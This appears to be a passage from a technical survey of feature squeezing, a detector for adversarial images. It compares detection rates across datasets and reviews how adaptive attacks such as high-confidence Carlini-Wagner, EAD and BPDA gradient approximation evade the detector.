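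Colour pictures lose more accuracy when squeezed. The 2×2 median filter lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures by about 5.5 percentage points, so it must change the label of more than one picture in twenty. When a confident network switches labels, the score is close to 2. To flag no more than 5% of ordinary pictures, the detector needs a threshold high enough to leave some of these switches unflagged. Harsher squeezing makes the problem worse. With 1-bit rounding on CIFAR-10, the threshold would have to be 1.9997, and the detector would find only 1.3% of successful attacks.

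On the colour images of CIFAR-10, the median filter alone, with a threshold of 1.1296, detects 83.6% of attacks, almost as many as all three squeezers together. Rounding to 5 bits would need a threshold of only 0.3301 on its own, but in the joint detector its distance has to exceed 1.1402, so it rarely affects the result. Xu and colleagues expected separate thresholds for each squeezer to work better. On MNIST, the two squeezers complement each other, detecting 90.3% and 86.8% of attacks separately and 98.2% together.

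### Attacks that survive squeezing

The joint detectors for colour images did much better against some attacks than others.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| JSMA, both targets | 83.7–88.5% | not run |
| Carlini-Wagner, all versions | 98.1–100% | 91.5–100% |

Each rate comes from roughly 50 images, so detecting a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. The overall rates of about 85% also depend on the choice of attacks. Six of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks were versions of Carlini-Wagner, the kind the detector handles best. The detection rate would be far lower if most attacks were FGSM, even though FGSM is the oldest and simplest attack in the table.

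On CIFAR-10, as on ImageNet, Xu and colleagues' explanation that FGSM and BIM make larger changes fits only FGSM. FGSM's average L2 distance was 0.86, but BIM's was 0.37. The Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack targeting the next class had a larger distance than BIM, 0.45, and the detector found it 98.1% of the time. The network was not unusually confident after BIM either. Its confidence was 95.3%, compared with 98.2% after the Carlini-Wagner attack.

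The detector misses an attack when the network gives the same wrong answer after squeezing. With a 2×2 median filter, the network classified 38% of the FGSM images correctly, up from 15% without it. Squeezing therefore corrected the network's answer for only about a quarter of the successful attacks, not far from the 20.8% that the joint detector found.

Increasing the size of the perturbation can make the same attack harder for feature squeezing to detect. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, tested feature squeezing on their own CIFAR-10 network. It detected 8.74% of successful BIM attacks with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, but only 0.34% with a budget of 16. The false positive rate was 5.07%, so an ordinary image was about 15 times as likely to be flagged as one with the stronger attack. A strong enough attack makes the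 network give the same wrong answer with and without squeezing, so the detector classifies the image as ordinary.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded feature squeezing by raising the confidence margin κ of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. They used the joint detectors and thresholds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and did not include the detector in the attack's objective. At κ = 10, the value in the original tests, no CIFAR-10 attack aimed at the next class evaded the detector, but 51% did at κ = 30 and 98% did at κ = 50. The average L2 distance rose from 0.37 to 1.95, and a distance of 1.95 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 9 on the 0-to-255 scale.

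On MNIST, 97% of these attacks succeeded at κ = 40, but the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.92, almost the full range from black to white. Sharma and Chen judged that the high-κ images had little visible distortion, but they based this on looking at examples themselves, without testing other viewers. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector might still choose a large κ, because a larger margin also helps an attack transfer to other networks.

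### MagNet at the same false positive rate

Meng and Chen's MagNet, also from 2017, is similar to feature squeezing but replaces the fixed filters with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained on ordinary images, so its reconstructions should keep their typical features and remove the attacker's changes. Large reconstruction errors, or differences between the classifier's outputs before and after reconstruction, are treated as signs of an attack.

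Xu and colleagues ran MagNet on their own networks and attacks. They then raised their detectors' thresholds until both methods had the same false positive rate.

| Images | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

These are detection rates for successful attacks. MagNet was clearly better on digits and feature squeezing on colour pictures. Feature squeezing also does not require training an autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, cutting feature squeezing's false positive rate from 4.93% to 1.28% reduced its detection rate from 84.53% to 61.88%.

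### When attacks are rare

If 100 images in a million are adversarial, a detector that finds 85% of them and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images will raise 85 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 590 is real, even though both rates seem good. The next table keeps the rates fixed and varies the number of attacks.

| Attacks per million images | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
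|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 8,500 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 85,000 | 45,000 | 65% |
| 500,000 | 425,000 | 25,000 | 94% |

The last row matches the half-and-half mixture of attacks and ordinary images in Xu and colleagues' experiments. With 100 attacks per million images, the detector could flag no more than about one ordinary image in 12,000 if half of its alarms were to be true. At the same attack rate, even the stricter CIFAR-10 setting from the MagNet comparison would give about 62 true alarms and 12,800 false ones.

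In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand.

The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary of detector quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Feature squeezing's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 95.74%, but a high AUC can hide poor performance at low false positive rates. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which is about a surgical robot, warns that AUC can stay high even if a few ordinary inputs have very high scores, and those few determine the threshold when false alarms must be rare. The robot's monitor makes 15,850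 decisions per hour of surgery, so a false positive rate of 5% would mean nearly 800 false alarms an hour.

False alarms at this rate are tolerable if the response is automatic and takes little time or computation. A phone app could ask for another photograph, or a server could send flagged images to a slower and more robust model, which would add about 50,000 classifications per million images. Having people review 50,000 images to find 85 attacks is much harder to justify. The drone that returns to base at every alarm would be useless, since at one image per second it would get a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

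An online service can do better by counting alarms per customer. Xu and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 detector flagged 22.22% of failed attacks, meaning adversarial images that the classifier still labeled correctly. A customer who sends 1,000 ordinary images would set off about 49 alarms, while an attacker whose 1,000 attempts all fail would set off about 222. This gap is too large to be chance, so the service could spot the attacker before any attempt succeeds. The estimate assumes that an attacker's queries resemble the test's failed white-box attacks. Customers with unusual pictures could also have high alarm rates, and an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts.

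### Comparisons with other detectors

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes feature squeezing as one of the best-established detectors based on filtering.

In the broadest independent test, from 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran eight detectors against static attacks on four datasets, with feature squeezing set up much as in the original experiments. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (smaller pictures in 200 classes). NIC, which checks the patterns of activity in each layer of the network, had the highest average on all four. The table gives average detection rates for white-box attacks.

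| Images | Feature squeezing | Its rank | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6% | 2nd of 8 | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.9% | 6th of 8 | 78.7% |
| SVHN | 35.1% | 7th of 8 | 85.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.6% | 6th of 7 | 100% |

The ranks are only a rough guide because the detectors had different false positive rates. Feature squeezing flagged about 5% of ordinary images and NIC about 10%. MagNet detected only 10.1% of the CIFAR-10 attacks, but it flagged only 0.77% of ordinary images. Feature squeezing's averages were also low partly because the attacks included many strong versions of BIM and PGD. Feature squeezing did somewhat better against black-box attacks, ranking fourth of eight on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

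Feature squeezing is also one of the least demanding detectors to set up, as Aldahdooh and colleagues noted, because it has nothing to train and no extra model to store. Running it takes more computation, because with three squeezers the classifier has to process every image four times. Of the eight detectors, NIC needed the most resources to train, store and run.

In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), Kaul, Babar and colleagues, who designed a rival detector, tested a version of feature squeezing that used only the 2×2 median filter. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it distinguished adversarial from ordinary images with 86.0% accuracy for the Carlini-Wagner attack, 74.4% for PGD and 60.9% for FGSM. It beat MagNet on 12 of 13 attacks, but on four of them its accuracy was between 50% and 53%, little better than guessing if half the images were adversarial. One of the four blurs the picture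 and another changes its colours or orientation, so neither adds a fine pattern for the median filter to remove.

Kaul and colleagues also tried three attacks published in 2023 and 2024 on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most attacks and most of its alarms are true. Feature squeezing scored 0.46 to 0.62, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for EA, a 2023 detector. Adding the other squeezers might have helped, though in the original CIFAR-10 tests they added less than one percentage point to the median filter's detection rate.

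## How adaptive attackers defeat feature squeezing

All the detection rates so far come from tests against static attackers. An attacker who knows about the squeezing can exploit it. For example, 1-bit rounding turns the plain grey picture described earlier into a digit. Xu and colleagues expected their detector to catch that picture easily.

To get past the detector, an attacker needs an image that the network misclassifies and that gets almost the same probabilities before and after squeezing. This is harder when the attacker starts from a real digit, because most of the digit's pixels are far from the cutoff.

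### Searching past a single squeezer

He et al. attacked each squeezer separately before attacking the detector. They drew 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the network already misclassified, and used the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to try to make the network give the rest any wrong label.

Rounding hinders this attack because its slope is zero almost everywhere. With 1-bit rounding, raising a pixel from 0.20 to 0.21 leaves it black, so the gradient is zero even if raising the pixel further would help. He and colleagues therefore ran the optimiser on the network without rounding. After each optimiser step, they rounded a copy of the current image and checked whether the network misclassified the copy. They repeated the search from several random starting points near the original and kept the successful image with the smallest L2 distance.

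This search does not optimize for images that remain adversarial after rounding. He et al. acknowledged that the search might fail in other settings, but it succeeded on every image at every bit depth they tried except 2 bits on MNIST, where it succeeded on 99% of images.

The median filter needed no such workaround because its output is always the value of one pixel in the window, so the slope is 1 for that pixel and 0 for the others. In a 2×2 window with values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the filter returns 0.3, and raising the third pixel by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. He and colleagues wrote their own version of the filter, placed it in front of the network and optimised the attack using the gradient through both.

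The table gives the average L2 distance of the successful attacks. The last row is for the combined detector, which used a 2×2 median filter with 1-bit rounding on MNIST and with 3-bit rounding on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 4-bit rounding | 1.39 | not tested |
| 3-bit rounding | 1.43 | 0.945 |
| 2-bit rounding | 1.69 | not tested |
| 1-bit rounding | 3.86 | not tested |
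| 2×2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 3×3 median | 1.29 | not tested |
| 5×5 median | 0.612 | not tested |
| Detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median filters gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew about them, even though the 2×2 filter was the best single squeezer against static attacks on colour images. The 5×5 filter made digits much easier to attack. A white pixel survives that filter only if at least 13 of the 25 pixels around it are white, so the filter probably erases thin strokes and makes the digit hard for the network to classify even before an attack.

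Rounding pixel values in MNIST digits to 3 bits or more barely increased the distance an attacker had to move an image. Only 1-bit rounding made a large difference, nearly tripling the distance to 3.86. That is equivalent to moving about 60 of the 784 pixels from pure black to the 0.5 cutoff.

An attacker may need even less than this. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked networks with 1-bit rounding, then shrank the changes by setting each pixel to its original value or exactly to the cutoff, whichever rounded the same way as the attacked pixel. A black pixel that the attack had raised to 0.9 could drop to 0.5 without changing the rounded image. This works when the network receives only the rounded image. The detector also has the network classify the unrounded image, so the attacker has less freedom to adjust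 the pixels.

### Attacking the detector

He and colleagues then ran two copies of the network, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and gave the optimiser the gradients from both. They left the rounded version out of the gradient but included it in the detection score. They kept an image only if its score was below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best on MNIST in an early version of Xu and colleagues' work.

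The attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. On MNIST, the average distance was 4.76, 23% more than for 1-bit rounding alone. The average score was 0.209. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.601, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 3 on the 0-to-255 scale.

The attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the ordinary ones, so by the detector's measure the attacked images were less suspicious on average. The comparison slightly favors the attack, because He and colleagues excluded attempts that scored above the threshold but did not filter the ordinary images in the same way.

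On CIFAR-10, beating the detector took a smaller change than beating 3-bit rounding alone, because the earlier search against rounding had missed smaller solutions. An image that scores below 0.3076 can lose at most about 0.15 of the wrong class's probability when rounded, so nearly all the images that beat the detector must also have fooled the network after rounding. The distances in the table are therefore upper limits on the change an attacker needs, and the limit for rounding on colour images is loose.

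He and colleagues tested whether several weak defences could add up to a strong one, and feature squeezing was one of the three combinations they tried. Another joined three unrelated detectors and raised an alarm if any of them fired. To attack this combination, they added an extra class, "adversarial", to the classifier and set its logit to exceed all the others exactly when one of the detectors fired. This turned evasion into an ordinary attack on a larger classifier, with one more label to avoid. The average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

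Combining defences may fail partly because images made to evade one detector often evade another. Of the images made to evade the detector of Metzen and colleagues, 92% also evaded that of Feinman and colleagues, but only 18% of images made to evade the second detector evaded the first. Warren He and colleagues concluded in an early draft that combining weak defences is not enough. In the published version, they say that a combination does not always do better, but that a future one might.

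### Searching among rounded images

He et al. also described an attack that stores, for every pixel, a set of adjustable numbers that determine the probability of each permitted level. With 1-bit rounding, they determine the probability that the pixel is white. Each step draws an image from these probabilities, classifies it, and uses the gradient to shift the probabilities towards images that the network misclassifies. The attack therefore does not rely on chance to find an image that still fools the network after rounding.

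A random draw has no useful gradient, so the attack uses Gumbel-softmax reparameterization. This replaces the draw with a smooth approximation so the gradient can reach the probabilities.

The attack again succeeded on every image, but it made larger changes. With 1-bit rounding on MNIST, the attacked images were on average 7.49 from the originals, almost twice the distance for the simpler search. Some of this is unavoidable because the attack always produces a rounded image, and rounding the original digits alone moves them by 2.57 on average. On CIFAR-10 with 3 bits, the attacked images were 2.32 from the originals and plain rounded copies were 2.27 away, so the attack needed little more change than rounding alone. He and colleagues suggested keeping the method for other defences that use rounding to hide the gradient.

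### The reply with a stricter threshold

Xu and colleagues responded in the final version of their paper by running attack code that He and colleagues had given them. They tested it on their own MNIST network with the detector they now recommended, using the same 100 digits as in their static tests. The attack succeeded on 68% of the digits when any wrong class counted, 44% when the target was the next class in the list, and 24% when the target was the least likely class.

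Xu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to their different network and to the new threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier 0.3076. Half the score is the probability that squeezing shifts between classes. If the network is almost certain of the wrong class before squeezing, that class therefore needs a probability of at least 0.846 in every squeezed copy under the old threshold, and at least 0.9986 under the new one. Against a single rival class, these probabilities require logit leads of about 1.7 and 6.5. An image that keeps the wrong class after rounding only by luck will seldom have a lead as large as 6.5.

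Xu and colleagues could use this threshold because squeezing barely changes the network's output for ordinary digits. It changes the output more for colour pictures, so their CIFAR-10 threshold is 1.1402, far looser than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had already beaten on that dataset. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector also included a non-local means filter that He and colleagues had not attacked. Xu and colleagues had no differentiable version of this filter, so they ran the adaptive attack on MNIST only.

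Another argument in the reply is that the attack is slow. Xu and colleagues measured about 20 seconds per digit, some 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, and He and colleagues reported up to three minutes. The delay is a problem for an attacker who needs thousands of adversarial images or has to produce one while a camera is running, but it hardly protects a system that a single image prepared in advance could harm.

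Xu and colleagues' main objection was that the attack could change any pixel by any amount. An attacker with no limit can always force an error, if necessary by making the digit unreadable. They clipped the changes at various sizes and measured the success rate again. At a limit of 0.3, which many papers treat as reasonable for MNIST, the attack succeeded on 1% of digits when any wrong class counted as a success, and on none when it had to produce a chosen class.

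### Raising the margin without modelling the detector

Sharma and Chen attacked the same MNIST detector, with the same network and threshold, and left the detector out of their objective altogether. As described earlier, they raised the confidence margin κ until the wrong answer survived squeezing. They also tried two other attacks. One was the iterative version of FGSM with a growing budget ε. The other, EAD, adds a penalty on the L1 distance to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

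c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

The L1 distance is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. Raising one pixel by 0.9 and raising nine pixels by 0.1 each both give an L1 distance of 0.9, but the squared L2 penalty is 0.81 for the first and 0.09 for the second. An attack that uses only the L2 penalty therefore tends to make small changes to many pixels. The extra L1 term weakens this tendency. That probably helps against 1-bit rounding, which erases small changes and keeps large ones.

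The table compares these attacks with Xu and colleagues' adaptive test. Any wrong class counted as a success, and the distances are averages over the images on which the attack succeeded.

| Attack on the MNIST detector | Success | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack | 68% | 2.80 | 0.79 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| EAD, κ = 20 | 80% | 2.77 | 0.92 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
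| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 |

EAD with κ = 20 succeeded more often than the adaptive attack at almost the same L2 distance. The gap was wider for targeted attacks. When the target was the least likely class, the adaptive attack succeeded on 24% of digits. The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 40 succeeded on all of them, but with a larger L2 distance (5.72 against 4.67). The two groups used different samples of 100 digits, but that cannot explain so large a difference.

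The rates of 68%, 44% and 24% therefore reflect the search more than the detector. He and colleagues had designed the search for a threshold of 0.3076, where a narrow margin was enough, and Xu and colleagues kept its other settings when they tightened the threshold. Requiring a wider margin would have worked better. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same weakness in many adaptive evaluations, where the attack took the defence into account but was still poorly suited to it.

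On CIFAR-10, the iterative FGSM attack got every image past the detector with an L∞ distance of 0.07 when any wrong class would do, and 0.30 when the attack had to produce a specific wrong class. For each goal, Sharma and Chen reported the smallest ε that gave the highest success rate, so a slightly less successful attack might have needed a much smaller change.

### How much change to allow

Sharma and Chen considered most of their images only slightly distorted, but conceded that iterative FGSM clearly distorted the MNIST images. Xu and colleagues thought many images from the adaptive attack would look suspicious or unreadable. He and colleagues called a distance of 4.76 on MNIST "still very small", though it is equivalent to turning about 23 pixels from pure black to pure white, or to shifting every pixel by 0.17. Neither He and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues reported asking anyone to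 read the attacked digits.

Xu and colleagues were right that the attacker's changes need some limit, because if an attacker redraws a 3 as an 8, a classifier that labels it 8 is correct. But a limit of 0.3 on each pixel does not fit the rest of their evaluation. In six of their ten static attacks on MNIST, the largest change to any pixel averaged far more than 0.3, and they still counted detecting those attacks as successes for the detector.

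| Attack on MNIST | Target | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, Carlini-Wagner L2 | next class | 2.87 | 0.66 |
| Static, Carlini-Wagner L0 | next class | 4.54 | 1.00 |
| Static, Carlini-Wagner L0 | least likely class | 5.11 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive | any wrong class | 2.80 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive | next class | 4.14 | 0.89 |
| Adaptive | least likely class | 4.67 | 0.88 |

For both chosen targets, the adaptive images were closer to the originals than the static L0 attack's images were, by either measure. If the adaptive attack is disqualified for changing the images too much, the L0 attack should be too, and the 98% detection rate would then have to come from the remaining attacks.

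On MNIST, limiting the attacker to changes of 0.3 per pixel largely explains why 1-bit rounding resists attack. An appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that in an average digit, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A change of up to 0.3 can flip the rounded value of only that 6%, or about 47 pixels, most of which presumably lie along the edges of strokes. An ordinary network with 1-bit rounding as its only defence misclassified at most 11.4% of digits under a white-box iterative FGSM attack with this limit.

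An attack beats the detector only if the wrong label survives 1-bit rounding, so an attack within the limit cannot succeed more often against the detector than against rounding alone. This supports Xu and colleagues' near-zero rates better than their own experiment does. They clipped the changes made by an attack designed to keep the L2 distance small, which can still change single pixels by a large amount. An attack that searched within the limit from the start might have succeeded more than 1% of the time.

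The protection is narrow, however. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* also reports that accuracy fell to 65% when the attacker rotated each digit by 20° before applying the same attack with the same limit. The network misclassified fewer than 5% of digits that were only rotated. When the attacker also flipped five random pixels, accuracy fell below 50%. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples did just as badly.

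Schott and colleagues concluded that Mądry and colleagues' well-known network was not much better than simple 1-bit rounding on MNIST. They also showed that the ranking of defenses can depend on the exact perturbation limit. At a limit of 0.3, the network beat one of Schott and colleagues' own models, which rounds its input to 1 bit, but at 0.35 it would have lost to that model.

A network can also resist every change within a limit and still be wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) examines a network that rounds pixels to 1 bit and resists changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel. Some changes of this size make people read a different digit, but rounding removes them, so the network confidently gives the old label.

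The dispute on MNIST is therefore about which attackers matter. An attacker who is allowed to change some pixels strongly can get past the published detector nearly every time, while one who must keep every change below 0.3 almost never can. Which limit is appropriate depends on how the classifier is used. A person checking scanned forms might notice bright specks around a digit, but an automatic reader would not flag them. Brown and colleagues stopped requiring attacks to be invisible when they designed patches, for much the same reason.

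The changes needed to evade detection are more clearly small on colour images. He and colleagues' adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 needed changes equivalent to about 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, even with coarser rounding and a stricter threshold than Xu and colleagues later used. Static attacks also evaded detection with small changes. The CIFAR-10 detector missed 45% of successful BIM attacks when Xu and colleagues tested it with changes of up to about 2 per value, and 91% when Aldahdooh and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8. A limit on the size of changes strict enough to exclude these attacks would also exclude most of the attacks that feature squeezing was meant to stop.

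Sharma and Chen's CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence on this point because the attacks changed the images more than is usual. Their L∞ distances of 0.07 and 0.30 are about 18 and 76 on the 0-to-255 scale, while papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use a limit of 8. The evidence doesn't cover attackers who want a particular wrong label, stay within 8 and face the full detector with its non-local means filter. He and colleagues left that filter out and accepted any wrong label, and Sharma and Chen went over the limit.

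None of these three groups reported an adaptive attack on the detector for ImageNet. Xu and colleagues' static tests are still discouraging, because the detector missed over a third of successful BIM attacks even though they changed each value by only about 1/255.

### Random cutoffs

A defender can try to hide the squeezer's exact settings from the attacker. Xu and colleagues proposed choosing them at random for each image, with a cryptographic random number generator so that nobody could predict them. They tested this on MNIST by drawing the cutoff for 1-bit rounding from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. The table gives success rates with no limit on the size of the change to the image.

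| Cutoff | Attack designed for | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.5 | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random | 0.5 | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random | 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

The middle row shows how a random cutoff weakens an attack designed for a fixed cutoff of 0.5. If the attacker raises a black pixel to 0.51, the fixed cutoff always turns it white, but the random cutoff does so only about 56% of the time. An attacker who expects the random cutoff can raise the pixel to 0.6 instead, and it will turn white about 95% of the time.

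The attack in the bottom row follows this logic by requiring the image to work with three cutoffs at once. It regained much of the lost success, and for the least likely class it succeeded slightly more often than the original attack had against a fixed cutoff. The average L2 distance rose from 2.80 to 3.63 for any wrong class and from 4.67 to 5.76 for the least likely class. Xu and colleagues noted that many of the resulting digits were unrecognisable. Their attack built on the same search that Sharma and Chen had outperformed, so a better attack might need less distortion.

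A random defence also gives the attacker another chance with every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 84% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some images may fail with almost any cutoff. A service that counts alarms would also have several warnings before the attacker succeeded.

### Adding noise before squeezing

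In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) moved the randomness from the squeezer to the image. Their method, Randomized Squeezing, adds a random amount between −δ and δ to every colour value, clips the result to the permitted range and applies an ordinary squeezer. The network classifies the squeezed image once, and no detector compares it with the original. Because the method needs no retraining, Sharad and colleagues could test it on the same networks and static attacks that Xu and colleagues used.

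The table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly, averaged over nine static attacks, with δ = 0.1 for the noise. The last column is for ordinary pictures with noise.

| Squeezer | Attacked, no noise | Attacked, with noise | Ordinary, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| 5-bit rounding | 30.6 | 68.0 | 63.0 |
| 4-bit rounding | 52.1 | 67.9 | 61.0 |
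| 2×2 median | 68.1 | 66.5 | 57.0 |
| Non-local means, 11-3-4 | 57.1 | 68.7 | 64.5 |

On ImageNet, adding noise to 5-bit rounding more than doubled accuracy on attacked pictures, but noise alone worked just as well. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the noise, and the median filter only lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. Noise helped against the attacks that squeezing alone handled worst. For example, adding it to 5-bit rounding raised accuracy against BIM from 0% to 55%.

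The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where noise with δ = 0.05 raised the accuracy of 5-bit rounding from 20.6% to 49.2% on attacked pictures but lowered it from 94.6% to 85.0% on ordinary ones. On MNIST, noise made 1-bit rounding slightly worse. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so small amounts of noise have little effect on how they are rounded.

Sharad and colleagues then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of it. They used 100 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target class, and rounding as the squeezer. They used BPDA, which replaces the squeezer with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient, and expectation over transformation to average over the noise.

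The attack still defeated the defence, but it needed more iterations and larger changes to the images. Without noise, it raised the target class's average probability to 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. With noise, reaching 0.6 took about 45 iterations at δ = 0.1 and 140 at δ = 0.2. Fooling the network with high confidence required a normalised L2 distance of less than 0.02 without noise, more than 0.025 at δ = 0.1 and more than 0.035 at δ = 0.2.

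Sharad and colleagues thought that this might be enough where an attacker has little time or can make only small changes. In most other cases the time is a weak obstacle, because 140 iterations is little work compared with Sharma and Chen's attacks, which ran 1,000 iterations for each of nine settings on every image. More noise would make the attack take even longer, but accuracy on ordinary pictures falls as δ grows.

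### Rounding with a secret key

Kaul and colleagues returned to the idea of unpredictable rounding in 2026. Their detector multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten, drops the remaining decimals and moves the result to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether the value moves up or down. With two decimal places, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the pixel ends up as 0.37 or 0.41 depending on its secret bit.

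Unlike Xu and colleagues' squeezers, this rounding is too fine to erase most attacks. With four decimal places, it can remove a change of at most about 0.0018, less than half the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The detector instead looks up the image's nearest neighbours in a collection of ordinary images, once by the network's features and once by the rounded pixels. An attack that changes the label tends to move the image to a different neighbourhood in feature space but leave it roughly where it was in pixel space. A small classifier learns to recognise this mismatch.

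Kaul and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows everything except the secret bits. The attacker optimises the image to reduce the mismatch, using a probability distribution over the possible keys, much as Xu and colleagues' attacker prepared for several cutoffs. Detection fell from about 97–98% against most static attacks to 84–90% against this attacker, across CIFAR-10 and two collections of small greyscale images.

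Xu and colleagues' random cutoff stopped only about 54% to 72% of attacks when the attacker prepared for it, but the two tests used different images and attacks. Kaul and colleagues also tested a detector they had designed themselves, and their figures hold only while the key stays secret.

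## Finding gradients through rounding, blurring and compression

He et al. could follow the gradient through a median filter but not through rounding, so for rounding they had to search for adversarial examples. A more general method appeared in 2018, and attackers have since used it against rounding, JPEG compression and many other operations.

### Why rounding seems to stop a gradient attack

Backpropagation multiplies slopes. For an image that passes through rounding first, the slope of the loss with respect to an original pixel value is

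(slope of the loss with respect to the rounded value) × (slope of the rounded value with respect to the original)

The second factor is zero everywhere except at the borders between levels, where the rounded value jumps and its slope is undefined. The product is therefore zero, however sensitive the network is to the rounded pixel. FGSM and PGD move each value according to the sign of its gradient, so they leave every pixel unchanged.

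Rounding pixel values deprives attackers of a useful gradient, but the network is no harder to fool than before. Plotted against a single pixel value, the loss is a staircase, with some steps higher than others. The gradient is zero on each step, so it gives the attacker no information about the next one, but a change of a few brightness levels may still reach it. Researchers call this gradient masking.

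*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several signs of gradient masking. A one-step attack may succeed more often than an iterative one, or a black-box attack more often than a white-box one. Random search may find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, or allowing larger changes to the image may not raise an attack's success rate. An attack with no limit on its changes may also succeed less than 100% of the time, as the adaptive attack in Xu and colleagues' reply did.

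### Rounding forwards, identity backwards

The method that Athalye and colleagues introduced is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real squeezer g when classifying the image, then replaces it with a similar but smooth function when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in is the identity, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. This gives

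gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, computed at g(x)

where f is the network's loss. In practice, the attacker squeezes the image, computes the network's ordinary gradient for the squeezed version, and applies the resulting step to the unsqueezed image.

In this example, a pixel starts at 140 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the attack changes it in steps of 3 within a budget of 8. With 4-bit rounding, the two nearest levels are 136 and 153, and the border between them is 144.5. The loss rises with the rounded pixel value, at a made-up slope of 0.02.

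| Step | Pixel before | Network receives | True slope | Slope under BPDA | Pixel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 136 | 0 | 0.02 | 143 |
| 2 | 143 | 136 | 0 | 0.02 | 146 |

The first step has no effect on the network, because 143 still rounds to 136. The second step moves the pixel past the border, so the network receives 153. An attacker using the true slope would have stayed at 140. BPDA works because the attacker keeps the unrounded value, so small steps in the same direction add up until they cross a border.

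The approximation makes the attack less efficient. If the loss falls when the network receives 153, the next step takes the pixel back to 143, and it may keep going back and forth. A pixel that starts at 136 can rise only to 144 within the budget, which is too little to change its rounded value, so every step that raises it is wasted. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly wrong.

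The real squeezer has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

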